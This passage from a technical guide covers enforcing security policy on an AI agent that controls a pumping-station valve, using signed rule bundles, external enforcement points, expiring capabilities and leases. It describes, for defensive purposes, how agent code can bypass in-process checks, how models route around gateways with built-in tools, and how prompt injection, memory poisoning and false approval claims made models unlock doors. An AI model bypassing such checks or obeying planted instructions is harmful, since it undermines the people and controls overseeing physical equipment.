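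The faulty update came from CrowdStrike, so a signature check would have accepted it. CrowdStrike explained in its preliminary review that a bug in its validator let the faulty content through. The company had relied on the validator's checks and on the success of earlier updates of the same type, the first of them in March. The faulty file made the software read outside its permitted memory, which crashed Windows. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the affected software's installations were online again. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists more deployment layers and acceptance checks among the remedies.

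A policy change triggered a Google Cloud outage in June 2025. According to Google's incident report, quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), Google had released new policy-checking code region by region, but no policy yet used the part of the code that later failed. On 12 June somebody inserted a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* describes the result as a global crash loop. Releasing the code gradually did not prevent the outage, because the policy that triggered the fault went everywhere at once.

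OPA installations can have the same weakness. Styra, which sells management software for OPA, says that engines connected to its product used to take the newest published bundle automatically, which made publishing riskier.

Suppose the operator wants to give 100 stations the same bundle. The server could offer it to two stations first, then to twenty, then to the rest. A station may take six hours to collect the bundle and another six to report on it, so each trial group needs up to 12 hours. The last station would have the new rules about 30 hours after the first release. All the stations can use the same signed file because the server decides when each one receives it. An attacker who delivers the file early would only bypass the trial.

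Thirty hours is too long to wait for an urgent restriction. A test station at the operator's office, with the same hardware and a permanent connection, could run the bundle for a few minutes before the operator sends it to every device. That would catch a crash, but not a problem that depends on conditions at a particular site.

The operator should count successful valve movements and refused requests as well as installations, because a bundle that wrongly denies everything still installs without error. The program that downloads updates must run separately from the policy engine, so that a station whose engine crashes at every start can still fetch the bundle that repairs it.

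### Catching edits after installation

If the scheduled check in ADR 0029 finds that an installed file no longer matches the lockfile, the device can raise an alarm or quarantine itself. Verification took a few milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, so the pumping station could run the check every hour.

Before restoring an edited file from the signed archive, the station should save a copy of the edit and report it. A silent repair would destroy the evidence, and the intruder could make the same change again.

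A file check doesn't cover rules that exist only in the engine's memory. OPA normally prevents callers from changing the parts of its policy that a bundle owns, and by default a bundle owns everything. If the publisher limits the bundle to certain sections, a program with access to OPA's interface can add rules elsewhere. The station should therefore restrict that interface to the enforcement point and the update program.

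OPA can also attach the active bundle's revision to each decision. The enforcement point can compare that revision with the one it recorded at installation and detect that the engine is still running bundle 41 although the pointer is set to bundle 42. Neither comparison is reliable once an intruder has administrator rights, because the intruder can also change the checking program.

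## Enforcing the loaded policy on every action

Bundle 42 is in force, but the 60 percent cap has no effect until a program checks each valve command against it and can block any that exceed it. If the agent can reach the valve without going through that program, the cap isn't enforced, even if the station verified the bundle correctly.

### Finding every path to the valve

Complete mediation means that no action can reach a protected resource without passing a check. It is hard to establish. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system whose kernel, its most privileged part, checks agents' tool calls. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the check covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. Son withdrew that claim after a recount found 59 paths, of which the check covered 43. Ten others needed no check because they only read information or touched nothing protected.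 The remaining six let an agent store or fetch data or exchange messages unchecked.

A check inside the agent's own process doesn't count as mediation. Son lists three ways the agent's code can bypass such a check without exploiting a bug: it can skip the call to the checking library, replace the library's function with one that always approves, or change the verdict afterwards.

An external check also fails if the agent keeps tools that bypass it. *aiAuthZ* reports tests with two agent runtimes in which the built-in shell, file and web tools stayed enabled alongside an external gateway. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without calling the gateway. The strongest of the paper's three proposed remedies is to keep all credentials at the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it can't log in to anything.

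At the pumping station, the operator would have to close at least these paths:

| Path to the valve | How to close it |
|---|---|
| The agent's valve tool | The tool can only send requests to the enforcement point |
| A shell or file tool that writes to the valve's serial port | Only the enforcement point's account may open the port |
| A message on the local network | The valve's controller accepts only authenticated commands from the enforcement point |
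| The controller's maintenance page | The agent's account has no password for it |
| A scheduled script left by an engineer | The script sends its requests to the enforcement point too |

The control panel in the pump house has to stay because people need it. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a laboratory coating machine whose operator panels and agent send commands through the same interlocks, so an interlock that stops a command from a panel also stops the equivalent command from the agent. Nobody has yet tested that machine's safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

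### When the model has to apply the rules

Zhan and colleagues measured how well models enforce a policy themselves. In their Edge SkillGuard experiment, a model controlled a front door and another agent asked it to unlock the door. The recorded state of the home either met the conditions for unlocking or failed one of them, for example because the latest evidence of the resident's presence was too old. Half of the unauthorised requests came with a false assurance, such as that the homeowner had approved, but none told the model to ignore its rules.

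The six configurations were Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B, each with reasoning switched on and off, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, all compressed to run on local hardware. The study had 9,510 episodes, including repeats with random sampling. The main comparison used 720 unauthorised and 360 authorised requests for each method:

| What applied the rules | Unauthorised requests executed | Range across configurations | Authorised requests blocked |
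|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with no rule | 87% | 46–100% | 1% |
| The model, with a one-line rule | 91% | 82–100% | 4% |
| The model, with the full policy in prose | 25% | 7–88% | 17% |
| A second model acting as checker | 18% | 2–48% | 9% |
| Edge SkillGuard's evaluator, outside the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The one-line rule required the model to confirm that the resident was home. The rise from 87 to 91 percent comes entirely from Mistral, so the rule didn't make models in general more likely to unlock the door for unauthorised requests. Without a rule, Mistral unlocked the door for only 2 of 60 unauthorised requests made as a bare instruction. In the other 58, it read the home's state, then stopped and said it lacked the tools to continue. When the request included a false assurance, it unlocked the door in 53 of 60 cases. With the one-line rule, it unlocked the door every time.

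Even with the full policy in prose, the models wrongly unlocked the door 183 times, and in 177 of those cases they had already looked up the state that forbade it. Most configurations failed mainly on near misses. On average, the six configurations accepted 69 percent of values that differed only in capitalization and 33 percent of readings that were one or two seconds too old, compared with 14 percent of clearly different values. Four of the six accepted no clearly different values.

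Some near misses are harmless, such as accepting "Phone" for "phone", but others are not, such as accepting a permission for `unlock(*)` where the policy requires `unlock(front_door)`. With random sampling, Llama and Mistral each gave different verdicts across runs on 26 of 60 unauthorised states. Llama had looked safe in the main test, where it executed 10 percent of unauthorised requests, but it had also completed only 17 of 60 legitimate ones.

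Zhan and colleagues then ran the external evaluator on a small home server with five policies, covering doors, a siren and a camera. It rejected all 682 generated violations and allowed all 150 authorised requests, taking about 1 millisecond for each. The models took between 0.4 and 5.4 seconds per request on a large graphics card. The researchers attached no physical lock and sent approved requests to a test inbox.

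A program generated the violations by breaking the policy's conditions, so the zero result shows that the evaluator applies a policy as written, but not that the policy is good enough. Without the two conditions about the resident's presence, the evaluator admitted all 24 requests with stale or unacceptable presence evidence.

### Seven conditions for a door

The front-door policy combines a lease, which a trusted "root agent" issues, with facts about the house:

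| Condition | A request that fails it |
|---|---|
| The root agent issued the lease | Another agent issued it |
| The lease names the sender, as identified by the message broker | The cleaning agent holds the lease |
| The lease covers `unlock(front_door)` | It covers `unlock(back_door)` |
| The lease matches the current version of the home's state | It was issued for version 40, and the home is at 41 |
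| The evidence of presence comes from a phone, the camera or the door button | It comes from the television |
| That evidence is less than 30 seconds old | It is 31 seconds old |
| The house is not in vacation or lockdown mode | The family is on vacation |

The first six are guards and the last is a deny condition. The evaluator never reads the text of the message, so a false assurance can't influence it. It handles malformed input as follows:

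| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The policy has no guards, an unknown operator or an unexpected field | The policy doesn't load |
| No policy covers the requested action | Deny |
| A guard's field is missing | Deny, even if the guard only requires "not equal to" |
| A value has the wrong type, such as text in place of a timestamp | Deny, without trying to convert it |
| A timestamp lies in the future | Deny |
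| A deny condition's field is missing | The condition doesn't match, so the request may pass |

The last row is a weakness because the vacation rule stops working if the program that records the house mode crashes and the field disappears. Exact matching causes a similar problem, since a mode recorded as "Lockdown" doesn't match "lockdown". A policy author can avoid both problems by writing the condition as a guard that lists the acceptable modes, so that a missing or misspelled mode fails the guard.

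### The matching rule for the valve

The station's first version of the rule checked only the action and the percentage, but whether an opening is safe also depends on the equipment's condition at that moment. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models on 15 pairs of identical commands to industrial controllers. In each pair, one machine state made the command safe and the other made it unsafe. For example, one command was to open an inlet valve when the tank was either 50 or 96 percent full. Without the state, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart, even with the rules. With the state, the models got between 0 and 13 pairs right. A program applying the rules got all 15 right, which was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers.

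A fuller rule for bundle 42 could read:

```
package station.valve

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "open_valve"
    between(input.percent, 0, data.limits.max_percent)
    input.state.control_switch == "remote"
    between(input.state.pressure_bar, 0, data.limits.max_bar)
    between(input.state.pressure_age_s, 0, 30)
    between(input.state.operator_reply_age_s, 0, 90000)
    between(input.state.since_last_move_s, 600, 1000000000)
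}

between(x, low, high) if {
    is_number(x)
    x >= low
    x <= high
}
```

The control switch is in the "local" position while a technician works on the valve. The 90,000 seconds are the 25-hour limit on the operator's last signed reply. The last condition makes the agent wait ten minutes between movements. Closing the valve needs its own rule without the pressure conditions, so a failed pressure sensor can't hold the valve open.

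The `is_number` test matters because Rego can compare values of different types and ranks null below every number. If the rule had only an upper limit, a null reading from a broken sensor would count as low pressure.

The agent supplies only the action and the percentage. The enforcement point reads the sensors and calculates the ages with the station's protected clock, since an agent that could supply the pressure could also invent it. With limits of 60 percent and 6 bar, and everything else in order, the rule gives these answers:

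| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Open to 40 percent | Allow |
| Open to 61 percent | Deny |
| Open to "40", sent as text | Deny |
| Open to 40 percent, with no pressure reading | Deny |
| Open to 40 percent, with a reading dated ten seconds in the future | Deny |
| Open to 40 percent, one minute after the last movement | Deny |
| Flush the pipe, an action with no rule | Deny |
| Open to 100 percent, with a note that the operator approved | Deny |

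The waiting time follows a design in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), where an agent changes settings on a working air-drying plant through a single write path. The software checks the setting and its range, whether a person has changed anything recently, and how large and frequent the changes are. It then writes the value, reads it back and records the command. Reading the position back would also let the station detect a jammed valve.

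### Between the check and the movement

The enforcement point may approve a command while the switch is set to "remote", and the technician may turn it to "local" before the valve moves. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, using a command to restart a conveyor and an operator who paused the line just afterwards. The conveyor started on a paused line in 567 of 1,100 trials when the last check used a copy of the line's state. This never happened in 1,100 trials when the controller checked its own state in the same cycle that executed the command. The trials used software controllers, not factory hardware.

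The station's valve controller should therefore check the switch itself immediately before it moves the valve. This check misses the case where the technician switches to local and back while a command is waiting. In the conveyor tests, a controller with a simple check executed 285 of 1,000 commands after a pause that the operator had already undone. The remedy was a counter that goes up each time the setting changes. Each command carries the counter value read when the command was checked, and the controller refuses the command if the value has changed since.

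The counter should cover only what the command depends on. When one counter covered all of a controller's fast-changing readings, 37 to 100 percent of valid commands failed. Processing time is not an obstacle, since one core of a Raspberry Pi 4 validated about 167 commands per second.

### Attacks that break no rule

Edge SkillGuard's perfect score seems to conflict with a less encouraging result from *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, November 2026). The paper added security layers one at a time and counted how many attacks each stopped. Each test set had 2,000 synthetic requests, and the attacks came from eight families. The baseline was role-based access control, where a user's role determines which tools are available.

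An external policy layer raised the share of attacks stopped from the baseline's 70.5 percent to 76.7 percent, averaged over ten test sets. Most of the gain came from one rule that keeps each customer's requests away from other customers' data. Compared with a baseline that already had this rule, the policy layer stopped 2.3 percentage points more attacks and wrongly refused about 4 percent of legitimate requests. Checks on credentials and on the software's integrity added another 0.8 points.

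The policy layer did little to stop memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information in the agent's stored memory. The success rate of these attacks fell from 64.1 to 57.9 percent in the main test set, a difference of nine requests out of 145.

The two studies differ in what they count as an attack. Every violation in the Edge SkillGuard tests broke a condition in the policy. The attacks that got past Ali and colleagues' policy layer were requests for a permitted tool and permitted data, for the right customer. Often the only warning sign was a raised risk score, which crossed the refusal threshold in 2.7 percent of attacks. Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks but refused 77 more legitimate requests. The 6.2 points are not a general estimate, because the researchers chose the mix of attacks and used no live model.

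At the station, an attacker might plant a false note in the agent's memory that the operator wants the valve at 60 percent every night. The agent then requests 60 percent, and the valve opens because the request meets every condition in the policy. The policy keeps the pipe from bursting, but it can't detect that nobody wanted the water released. A daily limit on the total flow would reduce the harm further.

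A model can catch some dangerous tool calls that fixed rules miss. Son's kernel combines fixed rules with a model that judges whether a call is dangerous. The rules alone stopped 10 of 37 dangerous calls. With the model added, the kernel stopped 30, but it also wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless calls. Each judgement took at least a third of a second on a desktop computer, and the kernel denies every call when the model is unavailable.

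That trade-off makes more sense for the station's reports than for its valve. A rule can limit who receives a report but can't evaluate the report's free text, and a delayed report does less harm than a valve that won't move. For either action, the model should only be able to add refusals, never to permit something the rules forbid.

### On the device or on another machine

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* runs on a separate machine from the agent. In tests with 15 models, up to 75 percent of attack scenarios could get past the models' own refusals and reach a tool. With the gateway, none succeeded, because the policy denied the tools the attacks needed to everyone but the owner. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, excluding the network. A comparable system that consults a cloud registry reportedly takes a median of 53 milliseconds, still far less than the second or two a valve needs to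 move.

The link is a bigger problem than the delay. If the operator's server had to approve every movement, the station's valve could move only during contacts, which come every six hours. Even a well-connected site can lose its connection. In a home network tested by Zhan and colleagues, a phone running an agent took 35.7 seconds to reconnect after losing Wi-Fi. *aiAuthZ* also ties each tool call to a recently verified message from a user, so an unattended agent would need a system account to sign its scheduled tasks. The key for that account would probably be on the station's own computer.

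A remote gateway also protects a wired valve less well than it protects a web service. The gateway can withhold a web service's password, but a valve connected directly to the agent's computer responds to any command that computer sends. Malware with administrator rights could bypass the gateway and operate the valve. To prevent this, something at the station, between the computer and the valve, has to check each command.

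A second small computer in the pump house can do that. It verifies the bundle, applies the rules and has the only connection to the valve:

| | Same computer, separate account | Second computer in the pump house | Operator's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the operator fails | Keeps deciding | Keeps deciding | Can't approve anything |
| Planted text misleads the agent | The rules still apply | The rules still apply | The rules still apply |
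| Malware has administrator rights on the agent's computer | Can bypass the rules | Can only send requests | Can bypass the rules if the valve is wired to that computer |
| Intruder in the pump house | Can tamper with it | Can tamper with it | Can't change the policy, but can turn the valve by hand |

The second computer is worth its modest cost where a wrong movement could break something. If it can't run a full policy engine, it can at least enforce the 60 percent cap and check the control switch. For an agent that only reads sensors, a separate account is probably enough.

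*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a central service, here the operator's server, write and distribute the policy while a small program beside each agent enforces it. The server takes no part in individual decisions, so if a device loses its connection to the server, new rules are delayed but the old ones are still enforced. The paper gives a reference design without measurements, but signed bundles already work this way.

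Zhan and colleagues suggest a further division, with fast checks on the device and a later remote check for high-stakes actions. The station could decide on openings up to 60 percent itself and hold any larger request, such as a full opening to flush the pipe, until the operator approves it at the next contact. The bundle has to state which actions can wait that long, because an urgent opening during a flood can't wait six hours.

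## Issuing capabilities that expire

Bundle 42 can stay valid for 18 days because the station has to get through a ten-day outage, but that is a long time for one agent to keep control of a valve. Suppose the operator replaces the agent on the second day. The bundle's rules are still right, since openings up to 60 percent are still safe, but the old agent should no longer be able to open the valve. The operator can let the old agent's access end without changing the rules if the bundle defines only what may be granted and the agent's right to act comes from a capability that soon expires.

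At the pumping station, authority then passes through three documents:

| Document | Issuer | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 42 | The publisher | The 60 percent cap, the other conditions, and the longest authorisation anyone may grant | 18 days |
| Authorisation | The operator's server, at each contact | The one agent that may open the valve, and how often | 12 hours |
| Capability | A small issuing program on the station | This agent's right to open this valve in this session | 10 minutes |

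The enforcement point requires all three, so no capability can permit an opening to 80 percent. Bundle 42 already blocks valve movements once the operator's last signed reply is 25 hours old. That limit now caps how long the operator may authorise an agent, and here the operator chooses 12 hours.

The usual alternative is an access list, which records who may use each resource. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, prefer capabilities because agents may be numerous and short-lived, and each one can carry its own proof of what it may do. That reason hardly applies to a station with one agent, which benefits more from expiry. A capability expires within ten minutes even if everyone forgets about it, whereas an access-list entry remains until somebody deletes it.

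### From file caches to tokens

The idea of a lease comes from file servers. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define one as a contract giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In their system, a workstation that fetched a file also received a promise that nobody would change the file without its consent for a short period, perhaps ten seconds. If the workstation then crashed or dropped off the network, the server could wait for the lease to run out and allow the change without having to reach the workstation. Similarly, the station's operator can't reach the device but can work out when its authority ends.

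Gray and Cheriton used measurements from a software build to calculate that ten-second leases would cut the traffic for checking files to a tenth of its level without leases. Total server traffic would be only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired. But their workstations could renew a lease in milliseconds, while the pumping station has to wait up to six hours to renew one.

Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed for web services, added a way to narrow a credential without going back to its issuer. The holder attaches restrictions, called caveats, by means of a keyed hash (HMAC), which only someone with the key can compute. For the valve, the chain could look like this:

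```
s0 = HMAC(station's secret key, random identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = open_valve")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 18:00")
```

Each credential contains the text of its caveats and only the last value in the chain. Whoever holds `s1` can add the time limit, compute `s2` and pass the result on. The recipient can't remove the time limit, because that would require `s1`, and nobody can compute `s1` from `s2`. The station recomputes the whole chain from its secret key and then checks each caveat.

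Only a program with the secret key can verify a macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge is a clear disadvantage compared with public-key signatures. They also list very short lifetimes as one answer to the problem of revoking credentials. Macaroons take so little computation to make that a service can issue ones that last only a few seconds.

### The fields of an AgentCap token

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a capability system for AI agents. The model proposes a tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. The policy engine signs each token with Ed25519, so the gateway can verify the signature without contacting the engine.

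A grant rule tells the engine which tokens it may issue. At the station, this rule would be part of the bundle. In AgentCap's policy language it could read:

```
grant open_valve {
  action: write
  resource: "station-17/valve"
  intent: [regulate_pressure]
  trust: >= 0.5
  requires: [read_pressure]
  ttl: 600s
  budget: 20
}
```

A token issued under this rule would have these fields:

| Field | Value at the station | Purpose |
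|---|---|---|
| Token identifier | `cap-7731` | Lets the gateway count calls and recognise a revoked token |
| Agent | `valve-agent` | No other agent can present the token |
| Action and resource | `write`, `station-17/valve` | The token is useless for any other device |
| Declared intent | `regulate_pressure` | Ties the token to a purpose that the policy lists |
| Session | `session-12` | An agent in another session can't reuse it |
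| Trust score | 0.8 | Records the agent's standing at the time of issue |
| Issue time and expiry | 10:00 and 10:10 | The gateway refuses the token after 10:10 |
| Call budget | 20 | The gateway refuses the twenty-first call |
| Prerequisites | `read_pressure` | The agent must already be entitled to read the pressure |
| Forbidden combinations | None here | Keeps an agent from holding two rights that are dangerous together |
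| Audit reference | `log-5520` | Points to the record of the decision |

The token contains the initial call budget, and the gateway keeps the running count. If the station kept that count only in memory, anyone could restore the used calls by cutting the power. The station should therefore discard its ten-minute capabilities at every restart. It should also save the count for the 12-hour authorisation before each command goes out, and protect that count the same way as the sequence number.

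None of the fields contains the percentage. A token gives the agent access to the valve, but the enforcement point still has to compare each requested opening with bundle 42.

AgentCap's engine checks seven conditions before it issues a token. The agent must not be quarantined, the engine's catalogue must list the tool, and a trusted source must support any sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. The policy must permit the declared intent. The agent's trust score must be high enough, the agent must hold the prerequisites, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination. The model declares the intent, so an attacker who controls the model can make it declare a permitted one. For this reason, Suresh and Gao don't treat the declaration as evidence of good behaviour.

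The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refused or otherwise anomalous call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal one closes 1 percent of the gap to 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. One refusal lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal calls in a row to qualify again. With that threshold, an agent that makes only a few calls a day could lose access to its valve for weeks after one mistake. With the threshold at 0.5, as in the rule above, the agent keeps access after the first refusal but loses it if a second follows soon after.

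The model should never see the token. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a wallet, a separate process that holds the agent's keys and credentials and presents them on its behalf. Because the key is never in the model's context, an instruction planted in a maintenance log can't make the model reveal it. The verifier can also send a random string for the wallet to sign, so a thief who has copied a token can't use it without the key.

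### Delegation that can only narrow

One agent may need to hand part of its authority to another. AgentCap allows this under five conditions:

```
child.action    = parent.action
child.resource  = parent.resource
child.budget   <= parent.budget
child.expiry   <= parent.expiry
child.depth    <  parent.depth
```

The depth is the number of further handovers allowed. It must fall with each handover, so every chain ends. Suppose the valve agent holds a capability with 20 calls that expires at 10:10. It may give a diagnostic agent three calls until 10:05, but not a capability that lasts until 10:15. When the diagnostic agent presents its token, the gateway follows the chain back to the policy engine and checks each step for a valid signature, properly narrowed limits and any revocation.

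Several other designs have a similar rule. In *AIP* (Agent Identity Protocol, 2026), each agent in the chain appends a signed block to the token, and verification fails if a block widens anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule to lifetimes and builds long-lived authority from repeated short grants, so every renewal leaves an audit record.

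The five conditions compare each child only with its parent. An agent with 20 calls could therefore give five other agents 20 calls each, and all five tokens would satisfy the conditions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) notes that call budgets in general limit each capability, but the total across a chain of agents can be higher. An enforcement point can prevent this by counting every call against the parent's budget as well as the child's. The pumping station has only one agent that needs the valve, so its operator can set the delegation depth to zero.

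### What AgentCap's tests measured

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of simulated tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the content the agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and 949 versions of those tasks that include an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
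|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | −2.0 points |

The researchers wrote the policies from the descriptions of the tools and tasks and froze them before the runs. They ran each condition once, so differences of two or three points in completed tasks may be partly due to chance. They left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for later work. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect, and others only tried to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

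Speed is no obstacle. Issuing a token took a median of 0.067 milliseconds and verifying one 0.080.

The benchmark results don't isolate the effect of expiry, because AgentCap combines it with checks on intent, prerequisites and the source of arguments, and no benchmark run removed expiry alone. A smaller scripted test suggests that expiry contributes little against planted instructions. The full system blocked all three malicious calls, but a version with only lifetimes and budgets let eight calls through before the budget ran out. That makes sense, because an agent acts on a planted instruction within seconds, while its token is still valid. Expiry is useful later, after the operator has withdrawn the agent or somebody has stolen a token.

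### When a lease ends

The operator's server and the station each have to decide when the 12-hour authorisation is over. They can't agree to the second, but the station must always stop first. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, has a rule for this, written for agents that run jobs on supercomputers. Each computer regularly sends a signed status message and receives a lease in return. It calculates the end of the lease on its own monotonic clock:

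expiry = time the message was sent + duration − margin

If the station starts counting when it sends its request for a new authorisation, it starts no later than the server, which can't grant the request before it is sent. The station therefore finishes earlier than the server by at least the margin, however slow the reply is. The two clocks needn't show the same time, because each side measures only a duration.

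For example, with a one-minute margin and a slow radio link:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00:00 | The station sends its request and starts counting |
| 06:00:20 | The server grants 12 hours and records the end as 18:00:20 |
| 06:04:00 | The reply reaches the station |
| 17:59:00 | The station stops accepting valve commands from the agent |
| 18:00:20 | The server treats the authorisation as over |

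If the station had counted from the arrival of the reply, the agent could have moved the valve until 18:04:00. By then, a technician who had heard from the operator at 18:01 that the valve was safe might have had a hand inside it. An attacker could extend the agent's authority to 05:00 the next morning by delaying the reply until 17:00. Under Metere's rule, that delayed reply would be valid for 59 minutes.

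Gray and Cheriton used a slightly different formula that subtracts the estimated message delay and an allowance for clock error from the lease length. That works on an office network, but an attacker can make the estimate wrong. Their analysis of clock faults still applies. A lease becomes unsafe if the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, because the holder keeps using the lease after it has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only cause early renewals.

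The margin therefore has to cover the worst drift between the two clocks. If each clock has the error of 50 parts per million assumed earlier, they can drift apart by 4.3 seconds in 12 hours. A one-minute margin easily covers this drift and the time the valve needs to finish a movement. After a power cut, the restart rules given earlier for the station's clock also apply here.

Metere used ten-second leases with a status message every second, and a supervising program paused each job when its lease lapsed. Publishing a new policy bundle cancelled every lease, so no permission remained valid after the rules it was based on were replaced. The station can likewise cancel its ten-minute capabilities when it switches bundles.

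Small devices can expire leases promptly. *Nexus* (2026) reports a test of five-second leases on network routes, run on a device with OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Unrenewed routes were first found missing between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after registration. Routes renewed every two seconds were still present at all 240 checks. The leases controlled where traffic could go rather than what an agent could do, but the timing problem is the same.

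### Choosing a lifetime and a budget

Suppose the station receives a 12-hour authorisation at 06:00 and the link fails a moment later. The operator then withdraws the agent, but the message can't get through. The issuing program on the station knows nothing about it and keeps renewing the agent's capability. If the agent can send two valve commands a minute, the most it could still send is:

12 hours × 60 minutes × 2 commands = 1,440 commands

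The ten-minute lifetime doesn't lower this total, because 72 capabilities fit into 12 hours and each allows 20 commands. The limit helps only if the station itself detects a problem and stops renewing the capability, after which the agent has at most 20 commands left.

A call budget on the authorisation lowers the total directly. With a budget of 50, a withdrawn agent can send at most 50 commands, however long it runs. Parakhin states the general result that the number of unauthorised actions can reach the agent's speed multiplied by the lifetime under a time limit, but never exceeds the budget under a call limit. In a simulation with 100 actions per time step and a lifetime of 60 steps, the time limit allowed 6,000 actions and a budget of 50 allowed 50. The simulation uses the same formulas, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real agents. *Identity Management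 for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, also recommends counting actions, since an agent can do a great deal within even a short lifetime.

The budget has to apply to the whole authorisation. A budget of 50 on each capability would never take effect, because the agent can't send more than 20 commands in ten minutes.

Bundle 42's ten-minute wait between movements also reduces the damage. It would let through at most 72 openings from the 1,440 commands. Parakhin distinguishes this kind of rate limit, which slows an agent that still has a valid credential, from a budget, which ends the credential once exhausted and forces the agent to ask for a new one. Under a three-day authorisation, the wait would allow 432 openings, while the budget would still allow only 50.

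With a budget of 50 valve openings and no expiry, an agent that opens the valve once a day would keep its authority for 50 days. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines leases by a number of protected actions but notes that a deployment can also set a deadline. The station should use both limits and end the agent's authority when either is reached.

The operator has to guess the right budget. If the agent opens the valve eight times on a normal day and 30 times in a storm, a budget of 50 leaves some room. An attacker who misleads the agent could try to disable the valve by using up the budget. The station can make this harder by counting only the openings that the enforcement point allows. With the ten-minute wait, 50 openings then take more than eight hours, and the station can get a new budget at its next contact, which is at most six hours away. Closing the valve should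 not count against the budget, so that the valve can still be closed when the budget runs out. Even so, the budget limits only the number of openings, and a single opening can release water for hours.

All these figures assume that the agent can't bypass the enforcement point. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), which also limits how much authority an agent can use over time, calls this the most demanding of its four assumptions.

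### When the outage lasts longer than the authorisation

A short authorisation limits what a withdrawn agent can do, but it also stops a good agent whenever the link is down for too long. For an outage that begins just after a contact, the options compare like this:

| Authorisation | Missed contacts it covers | Commands from a withdrawn agent, no budget | With a budget of 50 | Time without the valve in a ten-day outage |
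|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | None | 840 | 50 | 233 hours |
| 12 hours | One, except for the last minute | 1,440 | 50 | 228 hours |
| 13 hours | One | 1,560 | 50 | 227 hours |
| 25 hours | Three | 3,000 | 50 | 215 hours |

Twelve hours is slightly too short. If the noon contact fails, the authorisation ends at 17:59, a minute before the next contact, and the agent needlessly loses access to the valve. Thirteen hours avoids this with little downside.

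None of these lifetimes helps much in a ten-day outage. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a design that denies every action once a device has been out of contact for a set period. It acknowledges that an attacker can halt every agent in the area by keeping the network jammed, and proposes redundant routes to the server as a remedy. For the pumping station, that could be a satellite modem beside the radio link.

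The operator could also issue a longer authorisation and limit it with a budget. A ten-day authorisation with no budget would expose the valve to 28,800 commands. A budget of 50 would still allow the agent about five openings a day, and would limit a withdrawn agent to 50 in all. To issue a ten-day authorisation, the operator would first have to sign a bundle that raises the 25-hour limit.

As with the policy's age limits, less risky actions can have looser limits. Metere's system always allows reversible actions and requires a lease only for irreversible ones. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) likewise makes offline operation depend on both the action's risk and the lease.

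In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) objects to the whole approach. In this design, agents only make proposals, and a central service checks each one against the current rules before it is carried out. An agent that can't reach the service waits. This prevents agents from acting on outdated permissions and removes the need for lease clocks. Salas accepts that some deployments, such as the pumping station with its contact every six hours, have to work while disconnected. Salas tested local gateways as a fallback for them, but these again required leases and clock limits.

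### Draft standards

As of December 2026, operators have no finished standard to adopt for such authorisations. In *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, Kroehl (2026) argues that no current standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) covers what agents need and proposes a format. The document is an individual's draft from September 2026, without IETF endorsement, and expires on 10 March 2027 unless Kroehl renews it. A similar proposal, Michalak's *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (2026), expired in October.

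Kroehl's envelope has three parts: a mandate that lists the permitted actions, constraints on them, and a validity period. For the station's authorisation, the last part could read:

```json
"validity": {
  "not_before": "2026-12-08T06:00:00Z",
  "not_after": "2026-12-08T18:00:00Z",
  "single_use": false
}
```

The validity period is set by dates rather than a duration, so a delayed reply can't extend the authorisation, but the station has to know the correct time. A delegated envelope's validity period must fall within its parent's, and the earliest end date in the chain applies to the whole chain.

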